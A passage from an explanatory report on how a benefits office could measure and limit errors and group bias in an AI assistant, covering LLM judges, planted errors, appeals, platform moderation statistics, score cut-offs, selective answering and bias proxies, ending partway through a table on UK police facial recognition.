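As with human raters, disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. The office could send a caseworker the answers on which its judges disagree, along with a random sample of those that every judge passed. It could also pair a language model with a very different kind of judge, such as a program that compares every amount in an answer with the current official rates.

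### Assuming limits on a judge's errors

An office that cannot measure its judge's error rates might still assume ranges for them. Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of answers, and the office assumes a TPR between 70% and 90% and an FPR between 4% and 6%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives an error rate between 0.6% and 3.8%. Even with these fairly narrow ranges, the office cannot tell whether the assistant meets its 2% limit.

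Shen and colleagues' method for "boundedly bad judges" uses such limits alongside a small set of human labels. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested taking the limits from a judge's documentation, past evaluations or a related task. In the current version, they estimate the limits from the human-labelled answers, so the method depends less on figures from other sources but cannot replace the human labels.

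Assuming the wrong range for the judge's FPR can make the office confident in a wrong answer. If the true FPR is 5% but the office assumes it lies between 5.5% and 6.5%, the highest error rate it can infer is about 1.6%, so an assistant that was wrong 2% of the time would appear to be safely within the limit.

More data does not solve this. Shen and colleagues prove that if a deployer fixes TPR and FPR at slightly wrong values, the estimate settles on the wrong error rate as the sample grows. With little data, a slightly wrong assumption can still be better than none because it makes the estimate steadier, but this benefit shrinks as data accumulates, while the bias remains. Their proof covers only single assumed values, but their simulations show a similar pattern for ranges. A narrow range around a badly wrong value lost its advantage over PPI++, while a wider range was less affected by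 the error.

The estimate is again more sensitive to the FPR than to the TPR. At an error rate of 2%, raising the assumed FPR from 5% to 6% lowers the estimate by 1.3 percentage points, while raising the assumed TPR from 80% to 81% lowers it by less than 0.03 points. An office that has time to check only one should therefore check how often the judge flags good answers. This is also the easier check, because good answers are plentiful.

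### Planting known errors

The office plants errors by inserting answers it knows are wrong into the material under review, then counts how many the reviewers catch. Organisations that pay online workers to label data often use a similar method to find careless workers. If staff plant 50 errors and the reviewers catch 40, the detection rate is 80%. If the reviewers also find 16 real errors, the estimated total number of real errors is 16 / 0.8 = 20. With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from 66% to 90%, so the total could be between about 18 and 24. That range does not account for chance variation in the number of real errors found.

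Planted errors measure only how often reviewers catch errors. To estimate false alarms, the office would also need to plant answers it knows are correct. It should plant both in the review queue and never in replies to claimants.

The calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to catch as real ones, which is doubtful. The easiest way to plant a fault is to change a name, date or amount in a correct answer. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 900 answers from a small language model. Two model judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, were good at detecting answers that named the wrong thing but had much more trouble with answers that were not specific enough. Newer judges may do better on both, but an incomplete answer still gives a judge less to detect than a wrong name does.

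Suppose the assistant's 100 real faults consist of 40 wrong amounts and 60 missing conditions, and the judge catches 90% of the wrong amounts but only 40% of the missing conditions. The judge therefore finds 36 + 24 = 60 faults. If the office planted only wrong amounts, it would estimate a detection rate of 90% and a total of 60 / 0.9 ≈ 67 faults, about a third below the true number. Planting the two kinds in the right proportions would give the correct total, but the office does not know the proportions because it has not seen the faults its judge misses.

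Faults written by a caseworker also differ in style from the assistant's own. They are in effect the output of a different system, so the warning from Ameur and colleagues about reusing a judge's error rates applies here too. The office could instead plant the assistant's own past mistakes, such as answers that led to upheld complaints, but these are mostly mistakes that somebody found easy to notice.

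A planted-error test is therefore stronger evidence when reviewers fail it than when they pass. A judge that catches 49 out of 50 altered amounts may still miss most omissions, but one that catches only ten is clearly inadequate. A few planted orders containing an allergen would probably have revealed that the coffee brand's release gate never used the judge's verdicts.

### Complaints, corrections and appeals

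Once the assistant is in use, errors begin to have consequences, and some of these reach the office. They are valuable because they involve real questions and real harm. But every kind of report covers a selected part of the assistant's answers:

| Evidence | How an error gets into it | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | The claimant notices the error and reports it | Plausible answers, and errors in the claimant's favour |
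| Staff corrections | A caseworker happens to read the answer | Answers that no member of staff reads |
| Appeals | The error affects a formal decision, which the claimant contests | Bad advice that stopped someone from applying |
| Overturned decisions | The claimant sees the appeal through and wins | Cases that the claimant abandons |

Someone wrongly told that they cannot claim a benefit may be the worst affected but has no decision to appeal against. People who are ill, afraid of officials or not fluent in English may also complain less, so a group that receives more bad answers could still make fewer complaints.

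The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to r. Suppose 2% of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and 30% of the people wrongly treated appeal, as do 1% of everyone else. The office receives 1,580 appeals and upholds 600, or 38%. It would also uphold 38% if 10% of decisions were wrong but only 10% of the people wrongly treated appealed, along with 1.8% of everyone else.

Overturned decisions give a minimum for the error rate. If the appeal rulings are correct, 600 reversals among 100,000 decisions mean that at least 0.6% were wrong. Appeals can also reveal a kind of fault that nobody had thought to test for, and the organisation can then look for it in a random sample of decisions.

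### What online platforms report

Social media companies publish unusually detailed figures on errors by automated systems. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on how they moderate content, and the European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems.

The published figures range from below 1% to 59%, largely because they measure different things. TikTok (2025) reports the accuracy of its moderation in the EU, and Social Media Today quotes a later figure for TikTok's automated decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates the share of its removals that were correct. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers decisions that users appealed to the platforms themselves. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*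 (2026) comes from an independent body that hears users' disputes with platforms.

| Figure | What it covers | Share wrong or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, first half of 2025 | Moderation decisions | 0.8% |
| Social Media Today, on TikTok's second half of 2025 | Automated decisions | 2.4% |
| Meta, end of June 2026 | Removals on Facebook and Instagram | About 9% and 8% |
| European Commission, since the DSA applied | 165 million appealed decisions | 30% |
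| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Disputes in which it reviewed the content | 59% |

TikTok's two error rates describe different sets of decisions, so the apparent tripling may not be a real increase. The later figure is based on the share of decisions "confirmed as correct", and what that means depends on who confirms them. If a platform counted every removal as correct unless the user appealed and won, and only a quarter of users whose content was wrongly removed did so, a true error rate of 10% would appear as 2.5%.

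A small error rate can also mean a large number of errors. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If 2.4% of those automated removals were mistakes, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads.

In January 2025, Meta said that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and announced that it would rely less on automation for minor violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) then recorded less action against content in many policy areas, fewer appeals and fewer restored posts. The fall in appeals is weak evidence of better accuracy, because users had fewer removals to appeal.

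Meta has since published a direct measure called precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the content the company has acted on, whether or not anyone appealed. Two people may check the same item, and a third settles disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision for that quarter above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

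These figures are hard to compare with the December 2024 estimate, because that was a rough range and Meta has since changed what it removes. Precision would rise if a platform removed only the most obvious violations, even if its systems were no better at telling violations from permitted content. Meta also estimates prevalence, or how much violating content people still see, and says it stayed steady in most areas. But prevalence estimates also depend on labelling, and Meta attributed several increases in late 2025 largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

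The same mistakes can look common or rare, depending on the denominator. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was wrong, but Meta also described these mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million. A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that its error rate was stable in late 2025, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful actions.

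*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta told the newspaper that the models make 13% fewer errors than people, but this comparison alone does not give an error rate. If people were wrong 10% of the time, the models would be wrong 8.7% of the time. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action. A prominent group can get such an error noticed and corrected quickly, while an ordinary user may have to rely on an appeal.

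Appeals Centre Europe's 59% overturn rate comes from an even narrower selection of cases. Users had to know the body existed and bring a dispute it could hear, and the body then had to receive the disputed content. It overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. But in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions, or 72%, the platform did not send the content and the body found for the user by default. Counting those defaults as errors would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Missing material was most common in disputes over suspended accounts, where users brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes and the body had received enough material to review fewer than 150.

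## Score cut-offs for individual answers

A run-time check scores each answer before release to catch errors that complaints and appeals reveal only after the answers have reached people. If the score is below the cut-off, the deployer can block the answer and show a standard message, or refer the question to a member of staff.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and AI models, offers a check that scores each answer for grounding, meaning whether a source document supports it, and for relevance to the question (*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*). The check blocks an answer if either score is below its cut-off, unless the deployer has set it only to record the result. If the service displays answers as the model writes them, a user may read an irrelevant answer before the check has marked it.

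### What a score of 0.7 means

Many tools calculate a grounding score, often called faithfulness, as a fraction. DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a guide to a testing tool, describes how a language model lists the claims in an answer and judges each one against the source. The score is the number of truthful claims divided by the total. An answer with three false claims out of ten scores 0.7 and passes a cut-off of 0.7. Every claim counts equally, so an answer with nine true claims and the wrong appeal deadline scores 0.9 and also passes.

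The score therefore describes the content of one answer, not the chance that the answer is right. Even if it were an accurate probability, well over 70% of the answers released at a cut-off of 0.7 could be right, because most of them could score well above 0.7. For example, if 90% of released answers had a 99% chance of being right and the rest had a 75% chance, about 97% would be right.

Tools also differ in how they score unsupported claims. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines faithfulness as requiring support for every claim. DeepEval's guide gives a formula that counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the source, but later says that claims missing from the source count as unfaithful. AWS's "Classic" version lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. If the benefits assistant correctly added the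 office's opening hours to an answer based on a leaflet that omits them, its score could depend on the tool.

### Cut-offs that come with the software

DeepEval's default cut-off is 0.5, though its example code uses 0.7. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, Google Cloud, the monitoring company Fiddler and the software-testing company ACCELQ also publish numbers between 0 and 1, but these do not all control the same decision:

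| Source | Published number | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEval | 0.5 by default | Whether an answer passes the faithfulness test |
| AWS | 0.7 as a starting point for some uses | Whether the check blocks an answer |
| OpenAI | 0.7 in an example | The confidence threshold of a hallucination check |
| Google Cloud | 0.6 by default | Whether a claim needs a citation |
| Fiddler | 0.5 by default | Whether content counts as unsafe (higher scores are worse) |
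| ACCELQ | 0.85–0.95 for factual measures, 0.90–0.98 for safety | Suggested starting points for tests |

AWS says that a higher cut-off makes hallucinations less likely to get through, but it does not give an error rate for a cut-off of 0.7. Its *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* uses cut-offs of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance in an example. It suggests a high cut-off for a financial service and warns that this will block more answers.

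A cut-off can also have a different effect when the software changes. AWS warns that its Classic and Standard versions can score the same answer differently, and advises deployers to test their cut-offs on their own data before switching. If a deployer updates a Standard check and leaves out the version setting, the check reverts to Classic, and the same cut-off of 0.7 could release different answers.

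ACCELQ recommends using the current system's average scores as the first cut-offs. This may help a team notice when a new version is worse, but it assumes that the current version is good enough. ACCELQ also recommends aiming for 85–90% agreement between automatic and human verdicts. For the benefits office, the verdicts would then differ on at least 10% of answers, five times the error rate it tolerates.

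Suppliers may also advertise a detection rate. According to BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024), Amazon claimed that its grounding check could filter out more than 75% of hallucinations in various uses. A deployer cannot work out the error rate among released answers from the detection rate alone, which is also true when an LLM judge does the checking.

### Errors among released answers and among all questions

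Suppose that 5,000 of the benefits assistant's 100,000 monthly answers are wrong. A check with a cut-off of 0.7 withholds 10,000 answers, including 3,000 of the wrong ones. The office can calculate four different percentages from these counts:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Released answers that are wrong | 2,000 / 90,000 | 2.2% |
| Questions that get a wrong answer from the assistant | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2.0% |
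| Wrong answers that the check releases | 2,000 / 5,000 | 40% |
| Correct answers that the check releases | 88,000 / 95,000 | 92.6% |

The office misses its 2% limit if the limit applies to released answers, but meets it if the limit applies to all questions. The error rate among released answers is more useful to a claimant deciding whether to trust an answer, while the rate across all questions describes how many people the assistant misleads.

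A poor system can meet the limit under either reading. If the office withheld 60,000 answers at random, it would release about 2,000 wrong ones, or 2% of all questions, although 5% of the released answers would still be wrong. It could also meet a limit on released answers by answering only a few easy questions. A limit on errors therefore needs to be paired with a minimum share of questions that the assistant must answer.

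### Choosing a cut-off from labelled answers

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024), written by staff at the asset manager BlackRock, is an early proposal for choosing a cut-off systematically. It suggests that a deployer first establish its stakeholders' risk tolerance, then collect labelled answers and use them to choose and test a cut-off. The paper mentions questionnaires and hypothetical trade-offs as ways to establish risk tolerance but does not specify a method, and its calculation starts only once someone has supplied a number such as 5%.

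They compare several ways to turn that number into a cut-off:

- **Score distribution.** The simplest version calculates a range around the average score. With more data, this range shrinks towards the average, whatever the error rate. A better version compares how often right and wrong answers get each score and estimates the chance that an answer with that score is wrong.
- **Recall.** The deployer chooses the cut-off that passes a given share of the good answers.
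- **ROC curve.** This curve plots the share of good answers that pass against the share of faulty answers that pass, at every possible cut-off. The deployer picks a point on it.
- **Conformal prediction.** This method gives each answer a set of plausible labels: "faithful", "hallucinated" or both. It uses labelled answers to make the sets wide enough to include the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

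The estimate from score distributions depends on how common errors are. Suppose a score is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If half of all answers are wrong, an answer with that score has a 20% chance of being wrong. If 5% are wrong, the chance is 1.3%. The office would therefore overestimate the chance of error if it used a test set with many deliberate errors, unless it adjusted for the difference in error rates between the test set and actual use.

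Sarmah and colleagues say that a deployer that accepts only 5% hallucination needs a "confidence level" of 95%. This confuses the share of faulty answers that pass the cut-off with the share of released answers that are faulty. In their ROC method, 95% confidence means that 5% of faulty answers pass. If 80% of good answers also pass, and 5% of the original answers are faulty, then 0.3% of released answers will be faulty. If half of the original answers are faulty, 5.9% of released answers will be.

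The recall method can move the cut-off in the wrong direction, lowering it as the confidence level rises. Sarmah and colleagues tried it on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions, source passages and answers, labelled to show which answers were hallucinated. They scored the answers with three open-source tools, all using GPT-4o mini as the judge. With UpTrain's scores, the cut-off fell from 0.75 at 80% confidence to 0.5 at 90%, 0.33 at 95% and zero at 97.5%, because passing more of the good answers requires a lower cut-off.

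With DeepEval's scores, the cut-off was already zero at 95%. An office that accepted 5% hallucination and followed this method would release every answer, hallucinated or not. Sarmah and colleagues acknowledge that such cut-offs are uninformative and attribute them to the methods' limited ability to separate good answers from bad. But better scores would not remove the confusion between error tolerance and recall.

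Conformal prediction came closer to its stated targets, but often assigned both labels to an answer instead of one. In one version using UpTrain's scores at the 95% level, the sets included the true label 98% of the time and contained 1.63 labels on average. Since none was empty, about 63% of answers received both labels. The 90%, 95% and 97.5% levels all produced the same cut-off, so a deployer willing to accept 10% error would have used the same filter as one willing to accept only 2.5%. With the scores from RAGAS, the third tool, every answer received both labels at the 99% level.

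The 95% in conformal prediction also refers to all answers, not just released ones. If 37% of answers receive a single label and the label sets miss the true label for 5% of all answers, about 13% of the single labels are wrong. An office that released every answer labelled only "faithful" could not assume that 95% of them were faithful.

The tests used about half of HaluBench. Sarmah and colleagues removed very short answers, which left 9,616, and then removed another fifth that RAGAS or UpTrain had not scored. A live service still has to decide whether to release such answers. Newer judges may score more answers and separate good ones from bad ones more reliably, but the office would still need to specify which error rate to limit.

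### Guaranteeing a limit on released errors

Newer methods of selective answering, in which a system answers some questions and abstains from others, try to limit errors among the released answers directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) start with a calibration set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. For each possible cut-off, they count the errors among the answers it would release and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. They choose the cut-off that releases the most answers with this limit still within the tolerated rate. If no cut-off qualifies, the method returns none.

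This resembles acceptance sampling applied only to the answers that would be released. The office now chooses the tolerated rate and the confidence level separately. For a 2% limit at 95% confidence, it could reuse its earlier plans, which allow no errors in 149 answers or up to five in 523, but count only released answers. If it tried 20 cut-offs and divided the 5% risk equally among them, the plan that allows no errors would need 297 answers instead of 149.

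Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with error limits from 5% to 25%, repeating each test on 100 random splits of the data. At the 5% limit on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the models could answer between 24% and 72% of questions when the more precise of two calculations found a cut-off. For Vicuna-7B, it found a cut-off in only one of the 100 splits. The looser calculation found none in any split for six of the seven models. Dong and Shinnou did not test a limit as low as 2%. They also used a cut-off to mark TriviaQA answers, counting an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6.

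When the method rarely finds a cut-off, the cut-offs it does find are also less reliable, because they often come from splits in which the calibration answers happened to look unusually good. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the method found a cut-off for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits at the 5% limit. In those 14 splits, an average of 5.5% of released answers were wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, under which returning no cut-off counts as a success.

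The experiments also omitted the correction for trying many cut-offs, assuming that the error rate among released answers changes almost steadily as the cut-off moves. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a counterexample in which correct and wrong answers alternate in bands as uncertainty rises. With 25 calibration answers and a 20% error limit, an earlier method chose the most permissive cut-off that looked safe. It released no answers in 54% of calibrations, yet 20.8% of the answers it released across all calibrations were wrong.

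Another of their counterexamples shows that abstaining when a test fails is not enough. Suppose the limit is 20% wrong answers, but 40% are wrong at every score, so no cut-off can help. A safeguard releases answers only if a sample of 20 passes a statistical test and a second sample then also looks good. The first sample passes only if all 20 answers are correct, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. The safeguard therefore almost always abstains, but when it does release answers, 40% of them are wrong, which is twice the limit.

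A 95% guarantee about the calibration is therefore different from a limit on the long-run released error rate. For their own method, Wang and colleagues show that this long-run rate is at most

t + (1 − t) × 0.05 / (average share released)

For t = 2% and an average release of 90%, this is about 7.4%. The actual rate could be much lower, because the formula allows for the worst case in which every answer released after a failed calibration is wrong.

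One method starts from a strict cut-off that has passed a separate test and relaxes it by a limited amount. With a 20% limit, Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of CommonsenseQA questions, and 7.8% of those answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, the same model answered only 39% of questions, and a smaller model answered 0.4%.

The average error rate can also stay low when many answers near the cut-off are wrong. When the method relaxed its first cut-off for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, 23.4% of the additional answers were wrong, although the overall error rate remained far below 20%. An office using the cost rule should therefore check the answers that a lower cut-off would add, because releasing them could cost more than it saves even if the average stays within the limit.

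### When new questions differ from the calibration set

These guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases are like random draws from the same pool. As with acceptance sampling, a change in the mix of questions can raise the error rate even if the assistant and the cut-off stay the same. The office might face this every year when benefit rates change and more claimants ask about them.

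*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested hallucination detection when the mix of cases changed. On average, standard conformal prediction came about as close to its target recall as a method designed for such changes, but its results varied more. A deployer faces one mix at a time, so a good average across many mixes may not help it much.

A deployer can try to correct for a changed mix of cases by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble current ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied how to do this while guaranteeing that the model answers a minimum share of questions. Their method certified a cut-off in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the exact change in the mix, but in only eight when it had to estimate the change. None of the certified cut-offs broke its limits. When they calibrated on SQuAD,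 a set of reading questions, and then moved to questions about news articles, the method certified no cut-off.

Even this correction assumes that the chance of a wrong answer to any given question stays the same. If a rule changes and the assistant keeps giving the old answer, that chance rises for every question about the rule. The office would need newly labelled answers to recalibrate.

### How many answers staff can review

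Liu and colleagues point out that a guarantee covering only released errors can be met by answering almost nothing. The minimum share answered depends partly on how many questions staff can take. Some invented figures for the benefits office, at six minutes per referred question, show the trade-off:

| Cut-off | Questions referred | Wrong answers among them | Released answers that are wrong | Staff hours a month | Extra minutes per extra error referred |
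|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3.1% | 400 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2.2% | 1,000 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 20,000 | 3,800 | 1.5% | 2,000 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 40,000 | 4,500 | 0.8% | 4,000 | 171 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 sends another 20,000 answers to staff for review, of which 700, or 3.5%, are wrong. If a review costs £2 and an error costs £100, reviewing these answers still saves money, because the break-even error rate is 2%. But it takes 2,000 more hours of staff time a month. If the office has only 1,000 hours a month for reviews, it cannot use a cut-off above 0.7, and more than 2% of the answers it releases will be wrong. To meet a 2% limit, it would have to find more staff, improve the assistant or the check, or stop offering answers on some topics.

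The office can estimate how many questions a cut-off would refer by scoring recent answers, without labelling any of them. Checking the error limit takes more work because it requires labelled answers. Liu and colleagues found that the number needed roughly quadruples each time the margin between the requirements and what the system can achieve halves.

Reviewers can also miss errors, especially when they are short of time. Suppose they catch 90% of wrong answers when the cut-off is 0.7, but only 60% when it is 0.8 and they have twice as many answers to read. Assuming they never make a correct answer wrong, 2,300 wrong answers would reach claimants at the lower cut-off and 2,720 at the higher one, so the stricter filter would make the service worse. Even at 0.7, 2.3% of all questions would get a wrong answer, rather than the 2.0% given earlier, which assumed that no withheld error reached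 a claimant.

Referred questions are also likely to be harder than average. Wang and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which a smaller model passed CommonsenseQA questions to a larger one when it was unsure. Of the answers the smaller model kept, 8% were wrong, but the error rate for the whole system was 16%. The larger model must therefore have got about a third of the referred questions wrong. The guarantee covered only the answers the smaller model kept, so a deployer would need to measure the larger model's errors separately.

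Blocking answers instead of reviewing them still takes staff time, because many claimants who get no answer will phone. If 6,000 of 10,000 questions blocked in a month led to a six-minute call, staff would spend 600 hours on those calls. The other 4,000 claimants might find the answer elsewhere or give up on a benefit they could have received.

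## Bias limits when group membership is unknown

The limits so far apply to the benefits office's answers as a whole. A bias limit applies to the difference between groups. For example, it might require error rates for men and women to be within one percentage point of each other. A system can meet one kind of limit and break the other. Suppose the assistant gives 80,000 answers to the ethnic majority, with 1% wrong, and 20,000 to minorities, with 6% wrong. That makes 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 wrong answers out of 100,000, which meets the 2% overall limit, but the two groups' error rates differ by five percentage points. If 5% of answers were wrong in both groups, there would be no gap, but the overall rate would be well above the 2% limit.

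The office must also decide whether to measure the gap as a difference or as a ratio. Error rates of 0.1% and 1.1% are one percentage point apart, but the second is eleven times the first.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known bias limit is a ratio from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women who apply, the ratio is 42% / 60% = 0.70, which is below the limit of 0.80 that the employer would have met by hiring 48 women.

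The rule works poorly for rare errors. In the example above, 99% of answers to the majority and 94% of answers to minorities are right. The ratio of these two rates is 0.95, which passes easily, even though minorities get wrong answers six times as often.

The four-fifths rule is also unreliable with small samples. If an employer gives men and women a 50% chance of selection and ten of each apply, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time by chance. With 100 of each, this will still happen about 12% of the time. Under the Guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A smaller gap may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

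The four-fifths rule guided the agencies that enforce the law on disparate impact, which covers practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. It has never been a legal definition of discrimination. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority. Workers can still sue, because the order could not repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish similar ratios, but sets no minimum.

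### Estimating a gap without group records

Even when the office knows who belongs to each group, it would need about 1,140 marked answers from each group, or 228 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%. Many offices do not record ethnicity, so they have to estimate membership or do without it.

A *proxy* is recorded information that can be used to estimate group membership. US regulators have estimated borrowers' ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods, because car lenders are generally not allowed to ask. The simplest method puts each person in the most likely group, but labelling mistakes can make the gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose the assistant's error rate is 1% for the first group and 3% for the second, the groups are equal in size, and the proxy labels 80% of each correctly. Among people labelled as the second group,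 the error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6%. Among those labelled as the first, it is 1.4%. The measured gap is 1.2 points when the true gap is 2, so the assistant would appear to meet a limit of 1.5 points that it breaks.

Dividing the measured gap of 1.2 points by 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 recovers the true gap of two points, much as the Rogan–Gladen correction does for an LLM judge. This assumes that the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, which is false if the assistant's answers depend on names. Suppose half of a minority group have distinctive names and get wrong answers 4% of the time, while everyone else gets them 1% of the time. The group's true error rate is 2.5%, so the true gap is 1.5 points. A proxy that identifies only the people with distinctive names would give a gap of three points.

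In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analysed how inferring group membership from a proxy can overstate or understate a disparity. On mortgage applications, with location as the proxy for race, assigning each person to one group generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the probability required for assignment. Weighting each person by their probability of membership tended to understate it.

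An office that does not trust these assumptions can calculate the full range of gaps consistent with its data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) develops this approach. Suppose the office knows only that 20,000 of its 100,000 answers went to a minority group and that 2,000 answers were wrong. If all the errors fell on the minority, its error rate would be 10% and the majority's zero. If they all fell on the majority, the minority's rate would be zero and the majority's 2.5%. The minority's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 percentage points lower than the majority's to 10 points higher.

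Postcodes may not narrow this range. Suppose the office divides its answers into two areas:

| Area | Answers | Wrong answers | Minority share, weak proxy | Minority share, strong proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20,000 | 800 | 80% | 98% |
| South | 80,000 | 1,200 | 5% | 0.5% |

With the weak proxy, either group has enough people in each area to account for all the errors there, so the range doesn't change. With the strong proxy, only 400 of the answers in the north went to the majority, so at least 400 of the 800 errors there affected the minority. This narrows the possible gap to between zero and five points against the minority. When errors are as rare as 2%, a proxy has to identify group membership almost with certainty to narrow the range. The method still requires accurate population shares, and the people who use the assistant may differ from their neighbours.

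### Changing only the name

With a *counterfactual prompt*, the office can test for bias without knowing anything about real users. It sends the assistant the same question twice, changing only the name or the stated group, and compares the replies. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) used this method in *What's in a Name?*, asking models for advice about named people, for instance in negotiations over a car. The advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women. Including a relevant number in the prompt, such as a market price, largely removed the difference.

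Suppose the office tests 1,000 pairs of questions. In 30 pairs only the claimant with the foreign-sounding name gets a discouraging reply, and in ten only the other claimant does, a gap of two percentage points. Because a model's replies also vary at random, the office needs to check whether chance could explain the gap. If the assistant treated the names alike, the 40 mismatched pairs would split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

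The test assumes that a name signals only the group of interest, but a name can also suggest age, social class or religion, so the office may find a real difference and attribute it to the wrong cause. The test also assumes that the groups differ in no other way that matters. If recent migrants ask about harder rules, or write in unfamiliar English, the assistant may fail them more often even if it treats both names in every pair identically.

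OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) compared replies to users with different names and found that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. A language model compared the replies, and its judgements matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial and ethnic ones. The figures are therefore less certain for race and ethnicity, which many deployers would most want to measure.

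### Political slant

Political questions often have no correct answer to count errors against, and raters' standards may be as contested as the psychiatrists' were. A deployer can still measure whether a model behaves differently towards different political views. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording on each topic that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to engage without good reason.

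OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts pulled the models away from neutrality more than conservative ones did. In a sample of real use, fewer than 0.01% of replies showed signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 100 were political, the same finding would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political replies, and more if the judge missed some biased replies.

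Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) applied something closer to a counterfactual test. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair written from opposing sides, and a judge assessed whether the model had treated both with equal care. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%. A model scores well by treating both sides alike, which is a fair aim when they disagree about values. But if one side's factual claim is false, equally supportive replies would be a fault.

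A US executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be both "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies, issued guidance on putting this into contracts. Agencies must get suppliers to provide documentation and a way for users to report faulty outputs, but the guidance sets no numerical limit on slant. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. That month the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause that included the neutrality requirement.

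### The UK police face search

The UK police had a method that reduced a bias they had measured, but dropped it within weeks. Their Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, and facial recognition software scores its similarity to the stored faces and returns those that score above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month.

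Nobody can record the ethnicity of a person whose identity is still unknown, so the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software on volunteers. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes 401 people, recruited from actors' agencies and police cadets, who stated their own sex and ethnicity. The laboratory used their photographs to search about 180,000 custody images, both with and without a picture of the volunteer in the set. Cognitec released the tested version of the software in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

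In this table, a false match means that a search for someone who was not in the set still returned at least one person:

| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
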